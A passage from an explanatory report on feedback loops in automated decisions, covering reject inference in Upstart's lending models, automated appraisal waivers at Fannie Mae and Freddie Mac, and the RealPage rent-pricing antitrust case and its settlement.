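*Reject inference* is the practice of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, so that a model can be trained on them too. The easiest way is to use the existing model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes. In the example, the lender would label 80 of the 400 rejected nurses as defaulters and train the next model on all 1,000 applicants. The new model would then reproduce the old model's estimate of a 20 per cent default rate among the nurses. Some lenders also raise the assumed default rate for rejected applicants, on the theory that they were rejected for good reasons. In the example, that would move the estimate even further from the true rate.

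A lender can instead give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected ones. Suppose 30 other agency nurses got loans because one bank had looser rules, and two of them defaulted. If the lender counts each of the 30 about 14 times, they can stand in for all 430 nurses, and the estimated default rate falls to about 7 per cent. That is much closer to the truth, but it is still based on only 30 loans.

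The method also assumes that the approved and rejected nurses are alike in everything that affects repayment. If staff at the looser bank had read the nurses' bank statements and picked the most careful savers, the 30 they approved would make the rejected nurses look safer than they were. And if no lender on the platform had ever accepted an agency nurse, there would be no approved nurses to weight.

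The most informative method is to find out how the rejected applicants repaid other lenders. This gives real outcomes, but only for applicants whom another lender accepted. Suppose 250 of the 400 nurses borrow elsewhere and 15 of them default, which is 6 per cent. The other 150, whom every lender refused, would have defaulted at about 11 per cent, so the rate for the whole group is still about 8 per cent. The lender's new estimate of 6 per cent is therefore slightly too low, though closer than its earlier one, which was far too high. The outside loans may also have had different amounts, interest rates or dates, any of which can affect repayment.

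### Model 25

Upstart used a version of this last method in Model 25, launched in December 2025. It matched past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere, which added what it calls a significant number of people who had never borrowed through its platform to the training data. Gu said this would help the model understand consumers "whom we historically did not approve or win".

He also quantified the improvement. Upstart tracks how much better its model separates likely defaulters from likely repayers than a simpler "textbook" model does. On loans Upstart had already observed, Model 25 and its immediate predecessor together raised this advantage by about one percentage point, to 172.2 per cent. On loans it had not previously won, the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large.

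The contrast is large partly because the first gain, one percentage point, is so small. After a decade of work on the same kind of borrower, that may be all that is left to gain. Taken literally, though, 100 times one percentage point is 100 points. If the new model has the same 172 per cent advantage on the loans Upstart did not win, the old model's advantage there was at most about 72 per cent. Upstart does not claim this, and may have used a different scale for the second comparison. But any reading of the claim implies that, even after training on nearly 100 million repayment events, the old model was much weaker on people outside Upstart's own loan book. Accuracy figures calculated on observed loans could not have revealed this weakness.

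The claim does not show whether the earlier models overestimated or underestimated people's risk. Better separation means that the model ranks people by risk more accurately, which could come from recognising good borrowers Upstart had refused or bad ones it had lost to a competitor. "Did not approve or win" also includes people who declined Upstart's offer, and an error about them need not have denied anyone a loan.

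The company's announcement gives neither the number of people added nor the rule for deciding that an outside loan was "similar". It also doesn't make clear whether the test loans came from the same outside records as the training loans. If they did, the new model was trained on that kind of borrower and the old one was not, so a large gain would be real but unsurprising. The best test would follow the people Model 25 approves but its predecessor would have refused, and compare their repayments with the predictions. Those loans were less than a year old in October 2026, and most personal loans run for three or five years.

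### What outsiders have checked

Upstart also publishes a yearly comparison with traditional lending. In the *2025 Access to Credit Report*, its model approves 41 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 33 per cent lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself, as a statistical formula with seven inputs, and trained it on loans made through its own platform, so it learned from the same selected borrowers. The company then simulated the decisions that both models would have made on everyone who applied in 2025. It used Model 25, which came into service only in December, so most of the approvals in the comparison never took place. The simulation can show how many more offers the model would make at a given level of predicted risk, but not whether the extra borrowers would repay.

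A 2024 study by the company had put the advantage at 101 per cent more approvals. The drop from 101 to 41 may reflect changes in the comparison as much as changes in lending, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on either number. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, published earlier results of the same kind, with 27 per cent more approvals and rates 16 per cent lower, but said it had not replicated the analysis. Upstart then held a no-action letter, which the regulator issues to reduce legal uncertainty about a new product. In June 2022 the company asked to end that arrangement so that it could update its models without waiting for regulatory approval.

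Rating agencies provide a more independent check. In February 2026, KBRA (2026) reviewed bonds backed by 13 pools of Upstart loans. It affirmed its ratings on 14 classes of notes, raised seven and lowered one, which it expected to lose most of its principal. Such an agency has money at stake on its judgement only indirectly, but it works from actual repayments. However, it assesses whether bondholders will be paid, and bonds usually have a cushion that absorbs some defaults before the holders lose anything. Bonds can therefore earn a good rating even if the lender's model underestimated defaults. The review also contains no evidence about applicants who were refused.

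### The people who still decide

When a bank lets loan officers override a model's refusals, each override produces a repayment record that the bank would not otherwise have. Suppose the officers approve the 20 of the 400 nurses who seem safest, and one defaults. That doesn't establish the default rate for the other 380, since the officers did not choose at random, but it might prompt somebody to look further. Officers can be careless or prejudiced, and a bank may have good reasons to take this discretion away, but it then loses a source of training labels and the officers lose practice at judging applications.

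Upstart's own staff are left mostly with other kinds of work. According to the company, its analysts verify information and identify fraud, following steps that the software sets for each applicant. They also work with the engineers to automate more of the process. If their findings train the next verification model, this is a mild form of the codifier's curse. In late 2025 Upstart launched its first voice models for verification calls, which people had handled until then.

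Each loan now needs less of this work, according to the company's accounts. Upstart spent $158 million on customer operations in 2024 and $188 million in 2025, while the number of loans more than doubled, so the cost per loan fell from about $227 to about $126. Total headcount rose by only 18 per cent. These figures describe staffing, not skill, and some of the fall may come from simpler or smaller loans. An analyst who sees only the applications that software could not verify is in much the same position as the wholesaler's remaining clerks.

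The judgement about who is a good risk lies partly in the model and partly in the rules that the lenders write. A credit union that makes most of its personal loans through the platform still has to choose a minimum score and a target return, but it may no longer need anyone who can assess an applicant from scratch. Entrenchment depends on whether its staff could still do so if it left the platform. The credit union could test this by giving them old applications without the model's scores and comparing their decisions with what the borrowers later repaid, though the test would cover only applicants who had received a loan.

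## Home appraisals: from checking appraisers to waiving them

Upstart's models estimate how likely a person is to repay. A mortgage lender also needs to know what the house is worth, because its sale has to cover the debt if the borrower stops paying. In the United States, a state-licensed appraiser usually supplies that figure. The appraiser inspects the house, compares it with similar houses that sold recently nearby, and writes a report with an opinion of its market value. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, receive millions of these reports. Fannie Mae first used its collection to check appraisers' work, and now also uses it to decide which loans need no appraiser.

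### Why two companies can waive an appraisal

A 1989 law requires regulated lenders to obtain home appraisals from state-approved appraisers unless an exemption applies, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. When an exemption applies, how the lender must value the house depends largely on who will buy the loan. A bank that hopes to sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae has to use a valuation method Fannie Mae accepts. It finds out which methods are acceptable by submitting the application to Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system.

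The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) estimate that the two companies bought 33 per cent of the mortgages used to buy homes between 2018 and 2024. Another 25 per cent were neither sold to the two companies nor part of a government loan programme, but lenders still assessed them with automated systems built for one or the other. The companies' standards can therefore affect loans they never own.

### From checking the appraiser to accepting the price

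The first step was a common format for appraisal reports, the Uniform Appraisal Dataset. In the older version, an appraiser rates the view from a house as adverse, neutral or beneficial, and gives at most two abbreviated reasons from a list of eight. The format is crude, but it lets software compare one report with millions of others.

Fannie Mae's Collateral Underwriter uses past appraisals to assess the risk in each new one, so that a lender knows which reports to question. At this stage every loan still needs an appraiser, and each report adds to the database. In February 2026 Fannie Mae also gave access to appraisal management companies, the intermediaries that hire appraisers for lenders. According to the Appraisal Institute's *Fannie Mae Expands CU Access to AMCs* (2026), Fannie Mae insists that the tool does not replace appraisers' judgement, but some appraisers worry about how others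 will use its findings. If the intermediaries send back every report the software flags, appraisers may learn to write reports that it doesn't flag, which would make their valuations less independent of the model.

The same database helps to decide whether a loan needs an appraisal at all, in a process Fannie Mae calls value acceptance. Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2025) explains that the lender submits the contract price for a purchase, or its own or the borrower's estimate for a refinancing, in which a new loan replaces the old one. Desktop Underwriter combines the appraisal database with "proprietary analytics" and may offer to accept the figure. If the lender accepts the offer, Fannie Mae won't hold it responsible for an error in the value. Freddie Mac launched its equivalent, Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE), in June 2017.

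Fannie Mae does not waive appraisals for homes worth $1 million or more, buildings with two to four units, manufactured homes and some other properties. A lender must also order an appraisal if it has reason to think the house needs one. The system offers no waiver if any lender has uploaded an appraisal of the house in the previous 120 days, which presumably stops a lender from ignoring a low valuation and trying again without an appraisal.

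Value acceptance plus property data is a middle option. The lender sends a trained data collector, who need not be an appraiser, to record the layout and condition of the house. Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025) states that this person gives no opinion of value. The lender remains responsible for the description of the house and for whether it is safe and structurally sound, but not for the price.

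| Route | What people supply | What Fannie Mae no longer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, checked by Collateral Underwriter | A visit, a description of the house, comparable sales and an opinion of value | Nothing |
| Value acceptance plus property data | A visit, a description, and a price or estimate | Comparable sales and an opinion of value |
| Value acceptance | A price or estimate | The visit, the new description, the comparable sales and the opinion of value |

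The companies are asking for fewer appraisals but want more data from each one. The new version of the standard format has appraisers choose from 28 types of view and 20 kinds of site influence, according to Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Update* (2026). Appraisers also record whether a feature such as a pond is on the property, next to it or further away, which the old format had no standard way to express. NAMB's *The biggest appraisal change in 15+ years* (2026), a guide for mortgage brokers, adds that the new report describes the condition of individual rooms in machine-readable form, and that a licensed appraiser still sets the value.

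Fannie Mae set 2 November 2026 as the date from which lenders must submit only the new version, and 3 May 2027 as the end of the old one. *Not ready for UAD 3.6 by Nov. 2?* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the two companies let unprepared lenders request an exception as the November deadline approached. The richer reports should make future models better at valuing houses that no appraiser visits, so appraisers face something like the codifier's curse.

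### How many loans skip the appraisal

In September 2018 the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the companies' regulator, considered the risk from waivers minimal. The reason, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inspector General Says GSE Appraisal Waiver Program Poses Little Risk* (2018), was that only a small portion of loans qualified. Two years later, nearly 40 per cent of the mortgages that Freddie Mac funded had a waiver.

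The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, keeps the best running count of appraisal waivers. The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Waiver Rates in a Post-Pandemic World* (2025) reports AEI figures showing that the share of loans with waivers across both companies peaked at nearly 50 per cent in March 2021 and fell to 16 per cent by June 2025. The share then rose to 23 per cent in October 2025, 26 per cent in February 2026 and 28 per cent in March 2026, the latest month the Appraisal Institute cited when it wrote about waivers again in August.

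Much of this swing follows interest rates. Near the peak, waivers covered about two thirds of refinancings in which the owner only wanted a cheaper or different loan, but just 11 per cent of purchases, according to National Mortgage News. When rates fall, these refinancings surge, which raises the overall waiver share. Fannie Mae (2026) estimates that refinancing rose from 25 per cent of new mortgage lending by value in the second quarter of 2025 to 48 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, as the average 30-year rate fell from 6.8 to 6.1 per cent.

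Suppose that waivers cover a constant 15 per cent of purchases and 38 per cent of refinancings. If refinancing grows from 25 to 48 per cent of loans, the overall waiver share rises from about 21 to 26 per cent. By this rough calculation, the growth in refinancing would account for about half of the ten-point rise between June 2025 and February 2026. The other half could come from looser criteria, or from a shift among refinancings towards the simple kind, which gets waivers most often.

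In 2025, the maximum loan for a purchase with a waiver rose from 80 to 90 per cent of the home's value, and to 97 per cent with a property data visit (Kuehner-Hebert, 2025, *FHFA Updates Enable Faster, Fairer Mortgages*). Among Fannie Mae's purchase loans of 80 to 90 per cent of value, the share with waivers rose from about 2 per cent in March 2025 to about 9 per cent in March 2026. However, the Appraisal Institute's *The GSE Risk Barometer* (2025) gives about 17 per cent for September 2025, also from AEI data. Either lenders cut back sharply on waivers over the winter or the two figures count different loans.

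The change has hardly affected Fannie Mae's purchase lending as a whole. Its waiver share for purchases was 11.5 per cent in June 2025 and 11.4 per cent in February 2026, while Freddie Mac's rose from 17.1 to 19.9 per cent. The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026) shows that roughly four in five purchases still had a full appraisal in February, compared with about half of the simple refinancings.

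### Whether waived loans default more

*Lowering Credit Risk* (2024), by Freddie Mac employees Karamon and McManus, provides the most detailed evidence. They studied 5.5 million loans from 2017 to 2023 that met the basic conditions for a waiver, of which 3.3 million had one. Not counting pandemic payment pauses, 0.55 per cent of the waived loans fell at least 90 days behind, against 0.86 per cent of the others. Much of that difference arose because waived loans went to safer borrowers. After adjusting for credit score, loan size, debts and similar factors, Karamon and McManus estimate that 0.64 per cent of the waived loans would have fallen that far behind without the programme. The waivers are associated with a reduction of 13.9 per cent, or about nine fewer such loans in every 10,000.

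This does not show that skipping the appraisal made the loans safer, because the comparison group includes loans that Freddie Mac's model declined to waive. The model may just be good at picking safe loans. Correcting for this selection, as the study does in a footnote, shrinks the estimated benefit by 57 per cent and makes it too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original estimate. Waived loans were also more likely to be refinanced again, and a loan that the borrower has paid off can no longer default.

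House prices rose strongly for much of the period, and rising prices hide valuation errors. Suppose a borrower owes $240,000 on a house that the system accepted at $300,000 but is really worth $270,000. The lender believes the loan is 80 per cent of the house's value when it is 89 per cent. If prices rise by a fifth, the house sells for $324,000 and nobody notices the error. If they fall by 15 per cent, it sells for $229,500, which doesn't cover the debt, whereas a house worth $300,000 would have sold for $255,000, which does. The delay before lenders get feedback on a valuation therefore depends on the housing market, and may be many years.

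AEI also found that loans with waived appraisals defaulted less often than other loans with similar loan-to-value ratios, though the same selection problem applies. Neither analysis compares the accepted values with the houses' later sale prices, which would be a more direct test.

Buyback demands may become a weaker signal of error. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac finds a serious defect in a loan, it can make the lender buy the loan back. Milliman (2026), an actuarial firm, estimates that the lifetime chance of a buyback fell slightly in its latest study, from 0.293 to 0.287 per cent for Freddie Mac, and attributes the fall to more waivers. Because a lender that isn't responsible for the valuation has one less reason to face a demand, the fall need not mean that valuations are more accurate.

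### How independent the human appraisals were

The case for automation rests partly on the faults of human appraisals. Appraisers usually know the contract price before they start, and a valuation below it can stop a sale. Karamon and McManus review research on the consequences. Cho and Megbolugbe (1996) found that over 65 per cent of appraisals for purchases exceeded the price. Eriksen and colleagues (2020) found that appraisers who knew the price were more likely to value the home at or above it. Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017) found that appraisers who valued homes below the contract price tended to get less work later from the same lender. Freddie Mac has an interest in this argument, but the studies come from many researchers, and several found that model valuations predict default better than appraisals do.

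An appraisal that only confirms the price adds little to the database, just as crowdworkers' tags added little when they had seen GPT-4's answers first. Waiving the appraisal on a purchase may therefore lose less independent evidence than it appears to. The purchase price also comes from a buyer and a seller with opposite interests. A refinancing has no sale price, only an estimate from a lender and a borrower who both want the loan to go ahead.

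Critics have also accused appraisers of racial bias. Pinto and Peter (2021), of AEI, examined such claims in a preliminary report. One came from a press account of a house in Jacksonville, Florida, that one appraiser valued at $330,000 and another at $465,000. Two valuations of one house can't establish how common bias is or what caused the difference. Representatives of community banks told Kuehner-Hebert that waivers remove some of the subjectivity. Waivers may reduce the effect of an individual appraiser's prejudice, but if past appraisals undervalued a whole neighbourhood, a model that learns from them could repeat the error.

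### What a waived loan leaves out of the database

Each waiver draws on old appraisals without adding a new one. This is a case of selective labels, because the database gains an appraisal only where the system required one. It is unclear from Fannie Mae's account of value acceptance whether the accepted values also enter the database. If they did and the models were trained on them, an accepted estimate would resemble the wholesaler's "approved" invoices.

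Even then, the human share is large. The limit that Taori and Hashimoto derived would be about 1.4 times the one-round error at a waiver share of 28 per cent, and twice that error at 50 per cent, roughly the level for simple refinancings. But the limit is no more reliable here than at the wholesaler, because waivers go mostly to standard houses with plenty of data. If waivers became common enough, appraisers would see mainly unusual houses, and the evidence on ordinary houses, where models are used most, would go out of date fastest. Valuation Review's *Appraisal waivers examined at length* (2021) reports that researchers at the data company CoreLogic were already studying whether waivers leave appraisers with harder assignments.

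Several other sources still supply information from outside the model. The price a house sells for is usually a real outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and Freddie Mac's system uses public records and estate agents' listings as well as past data. Kuehner-Hebert reports that the regulator is also adding appraisals from loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), whose programme is for borrowers with small deposits. The database is most likely to lose up-to-date information about individual houses. If the last appraiser visited in 2016 and the owner has since neglected the roof, neighbouring sales will not reveal it. A property data visit would, but such visits were used for only about 2 to 6 per cent of loans in March 2026, depending on the company and the type of loan.

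A random audit could measure the loss directly. Fannie Mae waived about 630,000 appraisals a year between 2018 and mid-2026. Appraising 1 per cent of those homes, at $550 each, would cost about $3.5 million a year. The appraisers would have to work without knowing the submitted value, or their appraisals would be biased towards the contract price. The audit would also show how often the accepted value was far from an independent one, which default figures can't show.

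American mortgage policy has recently moved away from random checks. The FHA used to require lenders to send a second appraiser to the house for a random sample of at least 10 per cent of the mortgages that went through quality control. *FHA ends field review requirement for certain mortgages* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the agency made these field reviews optional in June 2026. The agency said their cost often outweighed their limited benefit, given that lenders also use software and desk reviews, in which somebody checks the report without visiting the house. The American Bankers Association, whose members paid for the visits, had asked for the change and noted that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already replaced their own mandatory field reviews. It argued that desk reviews are more consistent, although a desk reviewer sees only what the first appraiser wrote down.

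### The savings claim and the appraisers' reply

Fannie Mae argues that it matches the valuation method to the risk of the loan, and that borrowers save time and money. It estimates that appraisal alternatives saved borrowers $3 billion between January 2018 and June 2026, or about $550 on each of 5.34 million loans. Fannie Mae has a commercial interest in loans closing faster, but it also loses money when borrowers default on overvalued houses.

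The Appraisal Institute, whose members earn those fees, replied in *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026). It pointed out that the estimate averages about $353 million a year, and that Fannie Mae had not disclosed whether it subtracted the cost of property data visits. Most of the savings probably came from low-risk refinancings, so they are weak evidence about purchases with small deposits. The Institute asked for a breakdown by year, loan type, loan-to-value ratio and valuation method. These are fair objections to the arithmetic, but they concern what borrowers paid. A breakdown of valuation errors by the same categories would be more useful for judging the loop.

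### Fewer appraisers, and whether waivers are the cause

The number of American appraisers fell from about 120,000 in 2008 to under 96,000 in 2017, according to Working RE's *Under Pressure*. Waivers can't explain that decline, since Freddie Mac launched its programme only in 2017 and used it for less than 5 per cent of loans until 2018. NEREJ (2025), citing the Appraisal Institute's fact sheet for 2023, reports an estimate of 70,000 appraisers, 60 per cent of them over the age of 50. The two sources may use different counting methods, and both include appraisers of commercial property.

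Interest rates have affected appraisers' workload more visibly than waivers have. Appraisers were busiest in 2020 and 2021, when waivers were also most common, because cheap loans drove both. Appraisal volume stayed low from 2023 to 2025, even though waivers had fallen to 8.4 per cent of Freddie Mac's loans by mid-2023. Peck, in *2026 Market Update*, attributes the slump to high rates, which discourage owners from moving or refinancing. His trade magazine serves appraisers, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect of waivers. Still, the effect of waivers isn't small. If every loan with a waiver in March 2026 had needed an appraisal, the two companies' loans would have produced nearly 40 per cent more orders.

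Licensing explains much of the shortage of newcomers. A trainee needs a supervisor and, often, thousands of hours of practice. In a survey reported by RISMedia (2017), fewer than 20 per cent of appraisers trained anyone, often without pay, and lenders were unwilling to accept reports that a trainee had helped prepare. Bisnow describes a Philadelphia appraiser who needed nearly five years to qualify, after her first mentor failed to record her hours properly. GAO notes that North Dakota asked in 2018 for a temporary waiver of the federal licensing requirements because it had too few appraisers.

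The missing junior loop therefore began here before software removed much of the work. Waivers could make it worse by removing the ordinary houses that trainees learn on, but the available counts don't show that they have. The State of Utah's *AP Board Stats* (2025) lists between 106 and 119 trainees in every month from March 2025 to February 2026, with no clear trend. In Minnesota, 120 of 1,824 active licence holders were trainees in May 2026, according to the State of Minnesota (2026). The state held only four examinations for residential licences in the first quarter, and three candidates passed. The effect on skill is even harder to judge, because appraisers who handle fewer but harder houses might be losing touch with the ordinary market or getting better at difficult appraisals.

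The other half of the skill loop, in which scarce expertise leads to heavier reliance on software, is easier to see. Lenders expected the new report format to drive some older appraisers out of an already ageing profession. Two of them, AnnieMac and Lower, planned to rely on waivers and in-house teams to avoid a repeat of the high fees and delays of 2022 (McNamara, 2026, *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*). If other lenders do the same, a change meant to collect better data from appraisers could leave the companies with fewer appraisals.

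## Apartment rents: recommended prices that return as data

The sale price of a house is evidence that doesn't come from a valuation model. An apartment's rent can be weaker evidence, because the landlord may have set it using a recommendation from software that then learns from the signed lease. RealPage is the largest US provider of such software for ordinary apartment buildings. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it under antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords to the case.

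The Justice Department's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes the software in detail, but its account remains an allegation. It draws on internal documents and testimony, but the government chose the extracts and no trial has tested them. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting anything. A federal judge has since approved the settlement, which required the judge to decide only that it was in the public interest, not whether the allegations were true.

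### From one lease to the next recommendation

The government alleges that landlords who use RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), share detailed lease data that update every night. The data include the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people visited the building or applied. Landlords used the two products for about 3 million apartments. RealPage also had confidential data on more than 16 million apartments through agreements for its other software.

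RealPage retrained AIRM's models three or four times a year on data that included millions of signed leases. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, lists three models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment. The other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord has approved a new rent and one after. Training produces a set of parameters, much like the coefficients in a regression, and the software applies largely the same set to every client's buildings.

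Each night, AIRM forecast vacancies and applications and recommended a rent for every floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building). If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, it recommended changing the rent. To decide how much, it estimated how many tenants each possible rent would gain or lose, partly from competitors' confidential leases. Even if leasing was on track, it could recommend an increase because competitors' rents had risen. Its recommendation could be above the range of competitors' rents but not below it.

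The next morning the building's manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or override both. The software then worked out a price for each apartment and lease length. Once a tenant signed, the lease became part of the data.

### How RealPage discouraged overrides

According to the government, RealPage made it quicker to accept a recommendation than to refuse it. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to refuse them one by one and give "specific business commentary" each time. The manager had to name something the model could not take into account, such as nearby construction, and not just a preference for another price.

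RealPage's pricing advisers reviewed these refusals. Managers were supposed to finish by 9:30 a.m., and within an hour an adviser accepted the agreed prices and took any dispute to the manager's regional boss. A landlord could use its own revenue managers instead, but only after RealPage had certified them in a multi-day course that ended with a written exam. Clients of the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to adjust leasing agents' commissions to match.

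A setting called *auto-accept* could remove the morning decision altogether. It approved any recommended change within set limits, by default 3 per cent in a day and 8 per cent in a week. A rent of $1,500 could move by $45 in a day, or $120 in a week, without anyone looking at it. This was a narrow form of automated verification, because it checked the size of the change but not whether the rent made sense.

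Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. But the Justice Department quotes internal training material in which RealPage hoped to build enough trust for clients to "accept all recommendations". Advisers learned to persuade hesitant clients to switch the feature on with limits of zero, so that it accepted nothing. Then they only had to persuade those clients to widen the limits.

### How many recommendations landlords accepted

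RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1 per cent of it. By that definition, the average acceptance rate for new leases was between 40 and 50 per cent from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60 per cent of final rents were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent.

The government treats the wider bands as evidence of influence. They may be, but a manager who had never seen the recommendation might also set a rent within 5 per cent of it, since she would be looking at the same building and market. A better test would have managers write down a rent before seeing the software's, but the acceptance figures include no such comparison.

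The narrow definition can also understate the software's influence. A manager who keeps yesterday's rent may count as having refused today's recommendation, even if she set that rent by accepting an earlier recommendation. Some overrides also set rents higher than the software recommended. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, one landlord's representative wrote that they were doing this because the model had been too slow for about a third of the buildings they managed.

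### What the software can't learn from similar prices

A signed lease is a real outcome that often arrives within weeks. It shows that somebody would pay that rent, but not how many people would have applied at a lower rent or whether the tenant would have paid more. To estimate what another price would have earned, the software needs to compare similar apartments at different rents. The more closely managers follow its recommendations, the fewer such comparisons it gets. Other things being equal, if the spread of rents shrinks to a fifth of its former size, the software needs about 25 times as many leases to measure the effect of price as precisely.

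The recommended rents also vary, but they tend to rise when demand is strong, so a building may stay full after an increase because of the demand. Overrides are more useful because they come from outside the model, though they are not a random sample. If managers could refuse only for reasons such as nearby construction, most overrides would come from buildings in unusual conditions. The software would then have the least data on how ordinary apartments rent at prices other than the recommended ones, much as the wholesaler's clerks never saw the ordinary invoices.

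The effect of price is even harder to learn when competitors' rents move together. Suppose a building has 40 apartments to let at $1,500 a month. If it alone raises the rent to $1,550, six prospective tenants go next door, and its monthly income falls from $60,000 to $52,700. If the building next door raises its rent by $50 at the same time, the first building loses only one tenant, and its income rises to $60,450. When both landlords follow the same software's recommendations, most of the increases in the records will be joint. A model trained on those records may estimate that a landlord who raises the rent by $50 will lose one tenant, although a landlord acting alone would lose six.

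From the landlords' point of view, this estimate is correct as long as their neighbours keep following the software. The rent software could do harm by accurately predicting what renters will pay when landlords stop undercutting each other, whereas the invoice model was wrong about whether money was owed.

The government alleges a "feedback effect" that works faster than retraining and needs no new training data. When some users raise their rents, the software recommends increases to their competitors. In 2020 a RealPage executive noticed "eerily similar" trends at competing buildings that used YieldStar and acknowledged that the software had contributed to rising market rents. Training on the resulting leases may have made the effect stronger. This is an inference from the software's design, but a reasonable one, since forecasts can help bring about the results that confirm them.

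### More data and less discretion

The complaint combines two effects that can occur separately. The first is the market advantage of holding more data. RealPage put its own share of the market for this software at 80 per cent or more, and the government alleges that rivals could not match RealPage's confidential lease records. RealPage told prospective clients that using their competitors' data would help them outperform those competitors by 2 to 7 per cent.

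Landlords can gain this advantage even if their managers keep using their own judgement. Under one setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the software used competitors' future vacancies to price different lease lengths, even if the manager had overridden the rent for the floor plan. Conversely, if a landlord handed its pricing to software trained only on its own buildings, its managers would lose as much discretion, but the landlord would learn nothing confidential about its competitors.

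The allegations about advisers, written reasons and automatic acceptance describe what managers were encouraged or permitted to do, not what they had the skill to do without the software. Some managers still used their own judgement. In September 2021 a manager at Cortland, one of the landlords in the case, got rents from two competitors before deciding how to act on YieldStar's recommendations. That may be a problem under antitrust law, but it isn't a sign of lost skill. An employee of another landlord compared the number of vacant apartments with the number of leases needed to "gut check" the recommendations.

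Managers who left auto-accept running for years may well have become worse at setting rents, and new managers may never have learned. Their skill would be harder to test than a loan officer's, because nobody knows what an apartment would have earned at a different rent. A landlord could still choose buildings at random, have their managers set rents without recommendations for a few months, and compare income and vacancies with its other buildings.

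### RealPage's defence and the settlement

RealPage asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the list of filings in the Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the company complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about its software. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) says the settlement commits the company to changes it had already made.

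One argument for the defence is that landlords remained free to choose their rents. The government's own figures support this, since they show that landlords accepted no more than half of the recommendations, by RealPage's definition of acceptance. The government answers that a recommendation can influence a rent without determining it, and that sharing confidential data harms competition whatever the manager then decides.

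RealPage pays no damages under the settlement (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) instead restricts the company's data and software. Several terms affect the loop in which recommended rents return as data, but none stops it completely.

| Step in the loop | What the settlement changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | No new surveys of landlords for confidential data to use in pricing | Landlords can send RealPage their lease data |
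| Training | Other owners' confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from leases still in force | Older leases signed at recommended rents can train the models |
| Recommending a rent | No confidential data from other owners' buildings, with narrow exceptions | Competing landlords can use the same software |
| Accepting or refusing | RealPage may not impede overrides or reward acceptance, and landlords must set their own limits for auto-accept | Auto-accept and pricing advisers |

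The limits on training are stricter than the table shows. RealPage may train only one model on other owners' confidential rents, the one that predicts renewals after the landlord has approved a new rent. RealPage can't use those rents to train the model that predicts new applications. The existing models also can't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, so they can no longer learn from confidential data how renters in one city respond.

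These rules control whose data RealPage uses and how old the data are, but not how the landlord set the rent. A lease signed at a recommended rent is still not independent evidence after 12 months. RealPage may also still use the rents that landlords advertise publicly, and some of those will be its own recommendations.

The ban on impeding overrides is the term most likely to produce independent prices, because a manager no longer has to satisfy RealPage before choosing another rent. RealPage must also give landlords the option of letting recommendations fall as far below the range of competitors' rents as they can rise above it. If landlords use this option, the software should get more evidence about what lower rents would earn.

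For three years, a monitor will check whether RealPage's use of data, software features and meetings with landlords comply with the judgment. The government can extend this period by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. Its terms do not require RealPage to test its estimates against independently chosen rents, or landlords to keep their managers in practice at setting rents.

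### Objections and the case in court

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports stronger competition policy, objected that RealPage could keep collecting confidential data and giving competing landlords the same pricing rules. If RealPage recommended a 20 per cent increase to every client in a city, each landlord might safely adopt 10 per cent, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice. The recommendations would then raise rents even if they used no confidential data and no landlord formally accepted them.

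The Institute also criticised an exception for information about competitors that a landlord enters into the software. It argued that RealPage could use this information both to train its models and to recommend rents. The proposed judgment does in fact bar RealPage from training on it, but the main ban on using other owners' data in recommendations does not cover it. In a city with few large landlords, one of them could collect its competitors' figures and type them in, although the Institute accepts that collecting them might be illegal.

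The Institute's third objection was to the definition of "Subject Property", which could be read to let RealPage keep using all its clients' current data to advise each of them. The Institute thought the stricter reading was probably right, and the Justice Department had explained the term that way, but the Institute wanted clearer wording. It also asked the government to keep tracking rents in the affected cities and to reopen the matter if rents stayed too high.

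The Justice Department's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026) answered eight comments and stood by the settlement. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval on 19 May. The settlement ends only the federal government's claims against RealPage, and WSOC-TV confirmed at the time that North Carolina's case was continuing.

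The landlords have been settling separately. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed in July, bars the landlord from training its own pricing software on other landlords' confidential data, however old, but allows it to use any RealPage product that complies with RealPage's settlement. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for Pinnacle, filed on 4 September, describes a similar ban on outside software trained on other landlords' data. Pinnacle also has its own pricing software, so a landlord that stops using RealPage does not have to go back to having its managers set rents. The federal case against the remaining landlords continues.

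## Airline seats: forecasts that confirm their own errors

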